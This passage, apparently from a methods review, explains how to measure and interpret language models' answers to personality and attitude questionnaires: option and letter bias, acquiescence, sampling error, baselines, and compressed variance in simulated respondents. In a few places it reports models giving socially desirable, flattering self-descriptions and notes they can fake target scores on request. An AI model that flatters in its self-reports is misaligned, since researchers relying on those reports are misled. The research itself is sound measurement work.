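Other questionnaires produce very different figures. In *From Willingness to Practice*, 29 of 341 primary teachers (8.5%) gave the same answer to all 42 items, and 27 chose the midpoint every time. In *Validation of the CONSULT-PSYCHIATR Scale*, a study of why workers in Peru were reluctant to see a psychiatrist, 47% chose the same option for all ten items. People are much more likely to give similar answers to ten items about one kind of reluctance than to hundreds of statements about a whole personality. A model's modal share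 is therefore comparable only with that of people who answered the same items.

The length of the questionnaire also affects the modal share. Someone who answers five items at random on a five-point scale has a 96% chance of using some option at least twice, which gives a modal share of 40% or more. Over 989 items, random answers would give a modal share only slightly above 20%.

The reference group will usually include some people who weren't paying attention. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave students a questionnaire with an item that told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 of 1,112 got it wrong. *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* also puts the usual rate of careless responding at around 10%. A model could fall inside the human range only because its answers resemble those of careless respondents, so it helps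 to report the range before and after screening them out. Johnson had already screened his data, so his sample is a stricter reference than most.

Survey researchers also look at the longest run of identical answers. Among 206 older adults in *Validation of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS)*, the longest run averaged 4.3 answers, was seven or fewer for 95% of people, and reached a maximum of 14. This measure depends on item order, which is arbitrary when a model answers each item in a new conversation, so modal share is the more natural choice there.

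Another common check is the standard deviation of one person's answers, which *Understanding Psychological Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic Through ESM Data* uses to flag people whose answers vary unusually little. It works on models as long as the researcher calculates it before reverse scoring, so that a respondent who gives every item the same answer has a standard deviation of 0. OPT-30B's standard deviation is 0.76 on the raw answers and 1.10 on the scored ones, so calculating it after scoring, as researchers usually do, hides how little the raw answers vary.

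All these checks need items with varied content. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* points out that researchers have to mix items about different traits to distinguish people with extreme traits from people who choose the same option for every item.

A respondent can also have a normal modal share without having read the statements. In an experiment in *Careless responding detection revisited*, 357 conscripts rated a man they had watched on video. The researchers told one group to answer the last third of the questionnaire carelessly without getting caught. The longest run of identical answers and within-person variability did no better than chance at identifying this group. Measures of whether people gave similar answers to similar items did better.

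### How much distance chance produces

Two samples from the same population will differ a little by chance, and a distance can't be negative, so these differences don't cancel out. For two samples of n independent answers, the difference between their shares on option i has a standard deviation of √(2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n). The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding these up over the options and halving gives

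expected total variation ≈ Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (πn))

With the human shares in the first table, this comes to 0.11 for 100 answers in each sample and about 0.035 for 1,000. If the human sample is so large that its error is negligible, the figures fall by a factor of √2, to 0.08 and 0.025. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) gives the general rule that the error grows with the square root of the ratio of the number of options to the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many answers.

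OPT-30B's distance of 0.71 is far too large to be chance, but a distance of 0.11 is what we would expect between two samples of 100 from the same population. Averaging over many items doesn't remove this sampling error, because every item contributes a positive amount. A model that reproduced the human distributions perfectly would still have an average per-item distance well above 0 if each item had only 100 answers.

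A simple way to estimate the error is to split the human sample in half at random, many times, and measure the distance between the halves. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) did this for two attitude scales and compared the result with many ways of setting up the simulation:

| Scale | Wasserstein distance between human halves | Average for model set-ups | Range of the middle 95% of set-ups |
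|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a Just World | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut Feelings | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

In some set-ups, the model's answers were as close to people's answers as two halves of the human sample were to each other, while in others they were several times further away. A result from one set-up would show little about the rest.

A large distance between model and human answers can also look less alarming when compared with the distance between groups of people. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), models and people labelled text from parliamentary debates. The total variation distance was 0.49 between the combined models and people, and 0.45 between groups of people. A randomised baseline scored 0.75. The models therefore differed from people only slightly more than groups of people differed from each other.

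### Why answers are rarely independent

The formula for chance error assumes independent answers. Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent, because they all come from the same respondent.

Survey statistics has a standard correction for correlated answers. If answers come in groups of k, and two answers in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are equivalent to about n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if a model plays 100 people and answers an item 30 times as each of them, and ρ is 0.8, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 124 independent ones.

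Answers to different items aren't independent, because one respondent's traits and habits affect all of them and many items nearly paraphrase each other. For each country, Dey and colleagues drew as many sets of answers from each model as they had human respondents, including 212,625 for the United States. Those samples describe one model's answers to one prompt very precisely, but they don't provide the information that 212,625 different respondents would.

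Bootstrapping can take these groups into account. The researcher draws a new sample from the existing data, with replacement, recalculates the distance, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. The crucial decision is what to draw:

- To generalise to other people, draw whole respondents and keep all of each person's answers and repeated runs together.
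- To generalise to other items, draw whole items, or groups of similar items, and keep the model's and people's answers to each item together.
- To generalise to both, draw respondents and items in the same round.

Resampling individual responses usually makes the interval too narrow. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* does this for its Likert results, so its intervals would be too narrow if responses to the same question resemble each other. Xu and colleagues drew from 123 groups of related situations and found that every model was less varied than people. They note that their intervals don't include the uncertainty from recruiting different people.

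Bootstrap intervals for distances can mislead even when the groups are right, because resampling adds chance error that pushes the distances up, and the interval will almost never include 0. The distance between two halves of the human sample is a better guide to whether a model differs from people at all, though each half contains fewer people than the full sample, so the halves differ more by chance.

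### Baselines

The distance between model and human answers is easier to interpret when compared with how far very simple predictions fall from the human answers. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses three such baselines in a study of instant noodles. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties said what they would buy under 12 different promotions. The data had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Ten models then answered as each of the 52 people five times for every promotion.

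The pooled baseline combines people's answers to all 12 promotions into one distribution and predicts it for every promotion, so it preserves the human spread but not the differences between promotions. The uniform baseline makes every answer equally likely. The mean baseline puts all its probability on the human average for each promotion, so it matches every average exactly but has no spread.

These are the results for the number of packs people would buy, with two of the models:

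| Prediction | Average error in the mean | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human distribution | 0.582 | 0.641 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.425 | 1.467 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.726 | 1.810 |
| All at the human mean | 0 | 2.665 |
| Uniform | 4.481 | 4.623 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the smallest Wasserstein distance from human answers of the ten models, but its distance was still more than twice the pooled baseline's 0.641. Its 95% interval, from 1.251 to 1.698, is well above the baseline. Qwen3-VL-8B matched the human averages best but ranked fourth on Wasserstein distance.

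Moon and colleagues conclude that judging models by their averages can be misleading. The mean baseline is the clearest evidence, since it has no error in the averages but is still four times as far from people's answers as the pooled baseline. The models are weaker evidence, because the pooled baseline also beat all ten on the averages. Moon and colleagues also write that every model fell between the two baselines, but two models, at 2.977 and 3.155, did worse than the mean baseline.

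The pooled baseline was hard to beat here because the promotions had little effect on people, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses the human answers, which someone simulating a new survey wouldn't have. A model that loses to this baseline can still be useful, but its lack of spread increased its distance from the human answers more than any information it had about each promotion reduced it.

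The models did better at predicting which brand people would choose. Five of the ten beat the pooled baseline, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014 compared with the baseline's 0.074.

Four models always answered yes to the question of whether people would buy any noodles at all. Their divergence was only 0.025, because about 95% of the human answers were also yes. When people nearly all agree, a model can repeat one answer and stay close to them. But 0.025 was still a poor result compared with the pooled baseline's 0.001, because the models gave the same answer every time (a modal share of 100%) and people did not.

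The distances Moon and colleagues measured also depended on the prompt. Having the models write out structured background reasoning first raised the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.264 to 0.290. Describing each person in a structured data format instead of prose lowered it from 0.283 to 0.237. Moon and colleagues call the effect of reasoning the largest they found, but by these figures the format of the description changed the divergence more.

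For a Likert questionnaire, the pooled baseline can be the human answers to all items combined, which the researcher compares with the human answers to each item. A stricter version, used in *Probable but Not Valid*, predicts each person's answer to an item from how often other respondents chose each option for that item. If a model can't beat this baseline, its information about the respondent gives no better predictions than the other respondents' answers alone.

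### What to report

- The raw share of answers on each option, with the number of respondents, items and repeated runs, and a separate count of refusals and unreadable answers.
- The modal share and the effective number of options. If the model stands for one respondent, add the range for individual people on the same items.
- Total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence, plus Wasserstein distance in scale steps, all from answers before reverse scoring. For Jensen-Shannon, state the base of the logarithm and whether the figure is a square root.
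- The average per-item distance beside any pooled distance, and the items with the largest distances.
- The distance between random halves of the human sample, and the distances of the pooled, uniform and mean baselines.
- An interval for each distance, and whether the bootstrap drew respondents, items or both.

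## Finding out why one option dominates

OPT-30B chose "Moderately Inaccurate" for 93% of its answers, but this modal share doesn't explain why. The remedy depends on the reason. Shuffling the options cancels out a preference for the letter D, but it doesn't correct a tendency to disagree with every statement. If an option dominates because it describes the model correctly, no remedy is needed.

### Six explanations for one answer

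Two neuroticism items show how the explanations differ. "Worry about things" is positively keyed and "Keep my cool" is negatively keyed. Suppose the options run from (A) "Very Accurate" to (E) "Very Inaccurate", and the researcher then reverses the answer texts so that (A) is "Very Inaccurate".

| Explanation | "Worry about things" | "Keep my cool" | After reversing the options |
|---|---|---|---|
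| Preference for the letter A or the first position | Very Accurate | Very Accurate | Both become "Very Inaccurate" |
| Preference for the wording "Moderately Accurate" | Moderately Accurate | Moderately Accurate | No change |
| Agreement with any statement | Accurate | Accurate | No change |
| Retreat to the neutral option | Neither | Neither | No change |
| Socially desirable answering | Inaccurate | Accurate | No change |
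| A real tendency to worry | Accurate | Inaccurate | No change |

A response bias towards a letter, a wording, agreement or the neutral option produces the same answer to two items that are near opposites, such as one about worrying a lot and one about staying calm. A real trait produces opposite answers, but so does a habit of giving flattering answers, so comparing the two items can't distinguish the trait from the habit. A single pair can also mislead, because some people worry a lot and still stay calm, so the comparison needs many items.

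### Reversing the options and changing the labels

Reversing the options is the easiest test. If the model keeps choosing (A) although its meaning has changed, the choice depends on the letter or the position. Reversal can't distinguish a bias toward (C) from a tendency to answer neutrally, because the neutral option is third in both orders. Telling them apart requires an order that puts "Neither" somewhere else.

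Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured the preference for (A) in 43 models. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and defined

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options and P(A) is the probability of choosing (A), averaged over different option orders. A model that chooses answers by their content has an A-bias of 0, because each answer is labeled (A) equally often.

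In one of their examples, the question is whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "Yes" as (A), the model gives (A) a probability of 0.82 and (B) 0.11. With "No" as (A), the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15. After each pair is rescaled to sum to 1, (A) averages 86% across the two orders, so the A-bias is 0.36. "Yes" averages about 52%, so the model has almost no preference between the answers themselves.

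All the models were substantially biased toward answering (A), and the bias was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. It was about as strong after instruction training as before.

Reversing the options can't show whether a model prefers the letter A or the first position, because (A) always comes first. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters and positions separately for a group of models without instruction training, so that (B) could come before (A). Both preferences were statistically significant on most questions. The preference for the letter was more common, and it was also stronger, especially in small models.

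"A" may have an advantage because so many English sentences start with it. When (I), which starts even more sentences, replaced (B), the small models favoured (I). With letters such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters became somewhat less common, but the preference for particular positions grew. A researcher who changes the labels should therefore also shuffle the order, or one bias may replace the other.

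Averaging over all orders removes these preferences, but the averaged answers may contain little information. Models without instruction training spread their averaged answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Instruction-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but even GPT-4's were closer to an even spread than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions. These were factual questions about an unspecified person, so models may have more basis for answering personality items.

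The direction of an order effect is also hard to predict. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the answer options in 271 opinion questions for nine models. Seven models' answers shifted significantly. By the paper's measure, four of the seven shifted in the direction seen in people and three in the opposite direction.

If one answer still dominates after reversal, the next step is to reword it. Changing "Moderately Accurate" to "Fairly true of me" should remove a preference that depends on the original wording, but a model that agrees with every item should choose the new option just as often.

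### Leaving the statement blank

Song and colleagues found a default option in all five of their main models by using prompts with a blank statement. A blank prompt alone can't show whether a model favours a letter, favours a wording or tends to agree. Running it in both option orders helps, because a model that favours a letter will choose the same letter each time. The test is least useful for the neutral option, because "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" is a sensible response to an empty statement. A model that chooses it there may still answer real items well.

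### Comparing the two keyings

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned the comparison of keyings into a way of measuring bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, they treat a raw answer as

raw answer = 3 ± (trait − 3) + bias + noise

The sign is plus for positively keyed items and minus for negatively keyed ones. The trait therefore moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves both the same way. Let P be a respondent's average raw answer to the positively keyed items and N the average for the negatively keyed ones. With enough items the noise nearly cancels out, leaving

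P = trait + bias

N = 6 − trait + bias

Solving these equations gives the trait from half the difference and the bias from half the sum:

trait = 3 + (P − N) / 2

bias = (P + N) / 2 − 3

A model that always answers "Moderately Accurate" has P = N = 4, so its trait estimate is 3 and its bias is +1. A calm respondent with P = 2 and N = 4 has a trait estimate of 2 and no bias. The method detects a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, but it misses a model that always picks the neutral option, which also has a bias of 0 and gets the same trait estimate, 3, as an averagely anxious person.

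Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300, the 300-item Big Five questionnaire, to 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary models. Each model counted as one respondent and saw each item in a new conversation at temperature 0. For comparison, they used the answers of 20,993 people from Johnson's archive. They then calculated the correlation between P and N across respondents:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
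|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

People who agree more with statements like "Worry about things" agree less with statements like "Keep my cool", but models that agree more with the first kind also agree more with the second. The five constant responders raise the models' correlations, but without them the correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74.

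If trait and bias vary independently, the correlation ρ also gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias. The covariance of P and N is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, and P and N each have a variance equal to the sum of the two. So

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. For neuroticism, the figures are 84% and 9%, respectively.

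The figures of 81% to 90% are the share of the variation between models that comes from bias, not the share of a model's answers that is bias. If all 56 models had the same bias of one full point, bias would account for none of the variation, although every model would be badly biased. If their biases had a standard deviation of 0.3 points and their traits one of 0.1, bias would account for 90% of the variation, even though 0.3 points is a modest bias. Bias accounts for a larger share when models have similar traits, and the models' trait estimates did cluster near the middle of the scale.

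The half-sum is needed to measure the size of each model's bias. Among the open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were slightly less biased, but the correlation was weak (−0.14 to −0.25) and not significant for any trait. The proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok available in April 2026, did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

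Meyer and colleagues also compare each model with the average person, which makes even the best models look worse than people. This comparison is too harsh because averaging over thousands of people cancels out individual biases that run in opposite directions, while a single model's biases remain.

How a model's bias changes its apparent personality depends on which items the questionnaire includes. With a bias of +0.5, using only the positively keyed items would overstate every trait by half a point, and using only the negatively keyed items would understate every trait by the same amount. Someone could therefore make the model look more anxious or more agreeable just by choosing items.

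The cause of the bias remains unclear. Some models leaned towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom, so a general habit of agreeing could explain the bias only in those that leaned towards agreement. Meyer and colleagues suggest a new test that reverses the answer scale for only half of the items. A preference for one end of the list would then count towards the trait on some items and against it on others, and researchers wouldn't need to write new statements.

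### Rewording the items

Overlooking the word "not" explains little of this bias, and models can agree with two opposite statements even when neither contains a negation. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models answering a 50-item questionnaire often accepted both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

Tjuatja and colleagues measured agreement by rewording 176 survey questions with two answers, such as whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. They made each one a leading question, such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?", and measured how much more often a model chose the suggested answer. Six of the nine models chose it significantly more often, by about 2 to 19 percentage points. One chose it less often, and two showed no significant change.

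The same models also reacted to changes that don't affect people, so six out of nine may not reflect a human-style agreement bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the suggested answer 5.5 points more often after the leading question. On the same set of questions, scrambling the letters inside words, which people can read through, moved its answers 28.7 points in the other direction. Because scrambled spelling had a larger effect, the small shift after the leading question is weak evidence of agreement bias.

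Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that "Wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous and used plainer wordings. For a contract clause, the neutral question was whether the clause was valid or void. Other versions were "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Five models answered thousands of such questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. He concluded that in English, models lean towards the word "No", whether it means agreement or disagreement, except for Llama-3.3-70B in the "disagree" version.

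Braun's English counts don't support that conclusion well. For every version, he compared the number of "No" answers with how often the model chose the second option, "void", in the neutral question. This works for "Do you agree", where "No" means void. In the "disagree" version, "No" means valid, so the right comparison is with the first option. Llama-3.1-8B answered "No" to that version 1,390 times, far more than the 479 times it chose the second option in the neutral question, but less than half the 2,915 times it chose the first. With the matching comparison, "No" was rarer than expected in all five models.

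We can also add the shares of "No" from the two versions, using the same logic as the half-sum. A respondent who answers by content says "No" to exactly one of the two questions about each clause, so the shares add up to 100%. A total above 100% indicates a lean towards "No", and a total below 100% indicates a lean towards "Yes".

| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Total, before rounding the shares |
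|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 102% |

Four of the five models leaned towards "Yes", and GPT-4o was close to balanced. But compared with the neutral question, all five rejected the suggested answer more often in both versions. This looks more like a tendency to disagree than a preference for the word "No".

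The two studies conflict, since most of the models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested moved towards the suggested answer and Braun's moved away from it. The studies used different models, wordings and subjects, and opinions about the country are unlike classifications of legal clauses. Neither study used Likert items. I would not assume a direction for a new model from either one. A researcher can measure the direction on the actual questionnaire by comparing the keyings.

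### Testing for a retreat to neutral

A model that always answers "Neither" passes the test for bias, so the neutral option needs separate tests. In one such test, the researcher can remove that option. If the model was avoiding commitment, it should move to the "Moderately" options on either side, but if it preferred the third position, it should choose whichever option is now third.

Tjuatja and colleagues compared scales with and without a middle option on 126 questions. Removing the middle option significantly increased the share of moderate answers in six of the nine models, by 12 to 26 percentage points. This is consistent with models avoiding commitment, but the evidence is limited because answers that would have gone to the middle option must go to one of the remaining options.

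A second test is to add a "Don't know" option. If a model uses the middle option to express that it has no opinion, some of those answers should move to "Don't know". With "Don't know" available, five models chose the middle option less often, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it 12 points more often, which is hard to explain as a lack of opinion.

### Whether reliability answers the objection

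A stable response bias can make questionnaire items vary together, just as a trait does. The high Cronbach's alpha that researchers often report to defend a questionnaire may therefore reflect this bias rather than a trait.

Alpha can be a perfect 1 even when the models' answers don't depend on the statements. If one model always answers 2 on a scale of ten positively keyed items, another always answers 3 and a third always answers 4, alpha is 1 because the differences between the models are the same on every item.

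The keying determines how much a bias can inflate alpha. Under Meyer and colleagues' equation, the average covariance between two items of a long scale, after reverse scoring, is roughly

variance of trait + (2p − 1)² × variance of bias

where p is the share of positively keyed items. If all items are positively keyed, the bias counts in full. If half are, it drops out.

Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 scales and tasks, five from the personality questionnaire and 24 that measure attitudes to risk. In the models, the average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of negatively keyed items rose towards half (r = −0.95). On scales with few or no negatively keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which most psychologists would call good to excellent. On balanced scales, the items hardly correlated, and alpha even became negative. In people, the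 decline was much weaker (r = −0.41), and their answers stayed consistent on balanced scales.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the main case for meaningful scores in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models the same 300-item questionnaire, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Each model took them under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five instructions and five ways of presenting the options. The instruction-trained versions of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model had reliability coefficients in the mid to high 0.90s, while the version without instruction training had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67.

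A lean towards agreement can't easily explain those high figures, because the 300-item questionnaire is nearly balanced. If the share p of positively keyed items is between 40% and 60%, (2p − 1)² is at most 0.04, so almost all of the bias cancels out. A model's answers to positively and negatively keyed items moved in opposite directions as the prompt changed, which means the model responded to the items' content.

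The two studies can both be right because they measured different kinds of variation. Serapio-García and colleagues studied how one model's answers change between prompts, while Meyer and colleagues studied how models differ without an assigned character. A model may answer consistently when playing an animal-shelter worker or a keen gardener, but when it answers as itself, bias may account for most of the difference between its answers and another model's. An alpha from the first kind of study therefore doesn't show that a questionnaire can rank models by personality.

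Items also don't have to correlate strongly for alpha to be high. With 60 items for each trait, an average correlation between items of about 0.24 is enough for an alpha of 0.95.

Besides computing alpha, Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether the two personality questionnaires gave matching results. The average correlation between the two scores for the same trait was 0.90 for both GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, but close to 0 for models without instruction training. They also checked that scores for different traits did not correlate too strongly, but this evidence is weaker. The reported figures imply an average absolute correlation of about 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Correlations this large may reflect one general tendency, such as giving flattering answers.

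Their strongest evidence comes from text the models wrote. They described characters to four models, using adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" at nine levels of intensity, then had each model complete the questionnaire and write social media posts in character. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people.

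A model that only repeated one option could not have produced this result. But the same adjectives were in the prompt both times, and they ranged from one extreme to the other, which makes high correlations easier to get than among ordinary people. The experiment shows that these models can play an assigned character consistently in two formats, but not whether they have a personality when nobody assigns one.

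### Flattering answers

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared 244 models from 49 families on a Big Five questionnaire. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so the questionnaire was of very little use for telling models apart. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable from one another, with correlations of at least 0.92.

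Socially desirable answering would produce this pattern, since a respondent who always chose the flattering answer would look open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and calm. A shared response bias could also produce it if most items on those scales were keyed in the same direction, so the keying needs checking first. Zierahn and colleagues have more direct evidence of socially desirable answering. They found that models scored closer to the socially desirable end after instruction training than before it.

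That comparison shows what training changed, but not whether the model behaves differently or only describes itself differently. Developers train models to be helpful and polite, so a higher agreeableness score may be partly accurate.

Making respondents choose between statements that sound equally good can reduce the influence of desirability. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses this design, with a graded scale for how strongly the respondent prefers one statement. If "I finish what I start" and "I make friends easily" are equally flattering, a tendency to pick the flattering answer no longer determines the choice. The order of the statements can still affect it, so each pair should appear in both orders.

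### Models that know the scoring key

A model may also recognise the questionnaire. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait that an item measures. This alone doesn't show that they had memorised anything, because any good reader can tell that "is talkative" concerns extraversion.

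Better evidence comes from items with a missing keyword, which GPT-5 supplied 79% of the time and the average model 39% of the time. GPT-5 also gave the number of points each answer earns, including on reverse-scored items, with an average error of 0.01 points. Accuracy on this scoring task varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-405B had an average error of 2.29 points, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because it often reversed the scale.

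Han and colleagues then told the models to answer so as to reach a given score. On a five-point scale, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers missed by about 1.7. So a strong model can produce almost any profile when told to, including correctly reversing its answers between positively and negatively keyed items. The experiment doesn't show that models do this unprompted, but a correct reversal still shows only that the model understood the item. New items that have never been online can help check whether the model is giving a familiar answer because the questionnaire is familiar.

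### Evidence for a real tendency

If a tendency is real, it should also appear in what the model does outside the questionnaire. A researcher could test a model that describes itself as cautious by giving it tasks with a risky and a safe choice. Meyer and colleagues found that such tasks are as vulnerable to bias as questionnaires, because a model that always picks option B looks bold if B is always the gamble. The researcher could therefore vary which choice comes first.

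*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of giving 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable when the wording of the items and prompts changed, but they did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

Questionnaires written for people may ask about things that don't apply to a model, such as going to parties. Contreras tested this with the 300 items about language models' own habits. The items formed five groups with alphas of at least 0.93, but there was still a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

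## When a model stands in for many human respondents

Many researchers want a model to replace a whole sample of people, so they have it answer a survey hundreds of times, each time with a description of a different person in the prompt. The simulated people often give answers that are too alike, a problem called variance compression. This differs from single-option collapse, where one respondent repeats an option across items with different content.

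Suppose five simulated people answer five items on a scale from 1 to 5. Here are two possible samples:

| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample, each of the five people | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Second sample, person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second sample, person 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second sample, person 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second sample, person 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
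| Second sample, person 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first sample shows compression without collapse. Nobody repeats an option, so each person's modal share is 20%, but all five people give the same answers, so the standard deviation on every item is 0. The second sample shows collapse without compression. Each person chooses one option for every item, which makes their modal share 100%, but people choose different options from one another, and the standard deviation on every item is 1.41.

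Pooling all 25 answers hides both problems. A per-item comparison with people would expose the first, and each person's modal share the second.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites two early reports of low variation from 2024. Bisbee and colleagues found too little variance in simulated survey answers, and the answers also changed with the prompt's wording and when it was run. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 the same nuanced social-science questions and got zero or near-zero variation on several of them. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its repeated runs represented one respondent rather than many. Recent studies give newer models descriptions of real people and compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer.

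### One item answered for 30 employees

*Plausible but Not Valid*, the August 2026 audit by Mantas Lukauskas and Viktorija Šarkauskaitė, gave 37 models the same task as *Probable but Not Valid*. The models had to answer 68 items about work for 100 of 263 Lithuanian employees, using eleven facts about each person. The figures here come from a version that corrects the reverse-scoring error.

The audit also had 31 models answer 20 times for each of 30 employees, which separates differences between people from differences between runs. In its detailed example, the item "I don't like changes", eight of the 30 employees chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4, for a mean of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 0.83.

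When a model answered 20 times for the same simulated employee, the standard deviation of its answers averaged only 0.21. The standard deviation between simulated employees averaged 0.55, and in 29 of the 31 models it was below the 0.83 found among human respondents. Sampling more often would not close the gap, because one run per employee already combines both kinds of spread, and the combined standard deviation is only about 0.59 (√(0.55² + 0.21²)).

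The remaining spread in the simulated answers mostly did not match the differences between real employees. The correlation between a simulated employee's average answer and the real employee's answer averaged 0.05 and never exceeded 0.26. The models had relied on one fact in the profile, a rating of how relevant the changes at work were to the person. Their answers correlated with that rating at −0.72 on average, so simulated employees tended to dislike change more when the changes were less relevant to them. Among the 263 real employees, the correlation was only −0.14.

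Results from two models show why the mean and the spread are both weak evidence here. Gpt-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs. Its mean of 1.99 almost exactly matched the real employees' mean, but the standard deviation between its simulated employees was only 0.07. Gemini-3-flash used all five options, and its standard deviation of 0.95 was slightly higher than the real employees'. Its answers correlated with the relevance rating at −0.94 and with the real employees' answers at −0.10. For one woman who had chosen 4, the strongest dislike of change in the group, it answered 2 in 19 of 20 runs and 1 in the other.

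The 0.05 is uncertain because a correlation based on 30 people can easily be off by 0.18 in either direction. Averaging over 31 models doesn't help much, since they are all compared with the same 30 human answers. A profile of eleven facts also can't predict anyone's answer perfectly. The reliance on the relevance rating is much clearer, since −0.72 is far from −0.14.

Simulated people also varied less than real people on the rest of the questionnaire. In the median model, the standard deviation between simulated people was 0.55 times the human value on items about work performance and 0.47 times on items about engagement. People chose an end of the scale for 27% of their answers, compared with about 5% for the models.

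Compression can mislead someone who uses simulated answers to plan a study. Suppose two groups really differ by 0.46 standard deviations, the average difference between managers and other employees in the audit. A researcher needs about 74 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a model's answers reproduce the difference in scale points but have only 0.55 times the human standard deviation, the difference looks like 0.84 standard deviations, and 22 people per group seem enough. A real study of that size would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference.

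### Answers that follow the profile too closely

In November 2026, Suchecki and Florès reported a much larger comparison of this kind. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each based on a real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 about their values, such as how much they cared about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for each person, one question per prompt.

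Suchecki and Florès then used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts in the profile, and tested it on people it had not been fitted to. They ran the same regression on the human answers and on each model's answers. This splits the variance into the part the profile predicts and a remainder. The table gives both parts as multiples of the total human variance, averaged over the 15 questions.

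| Respondents | Predicted by the profile | Not predicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The profile accounts for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Simulated people with the same profile hardly disagree with one another, whereas real people disagree a great deal.

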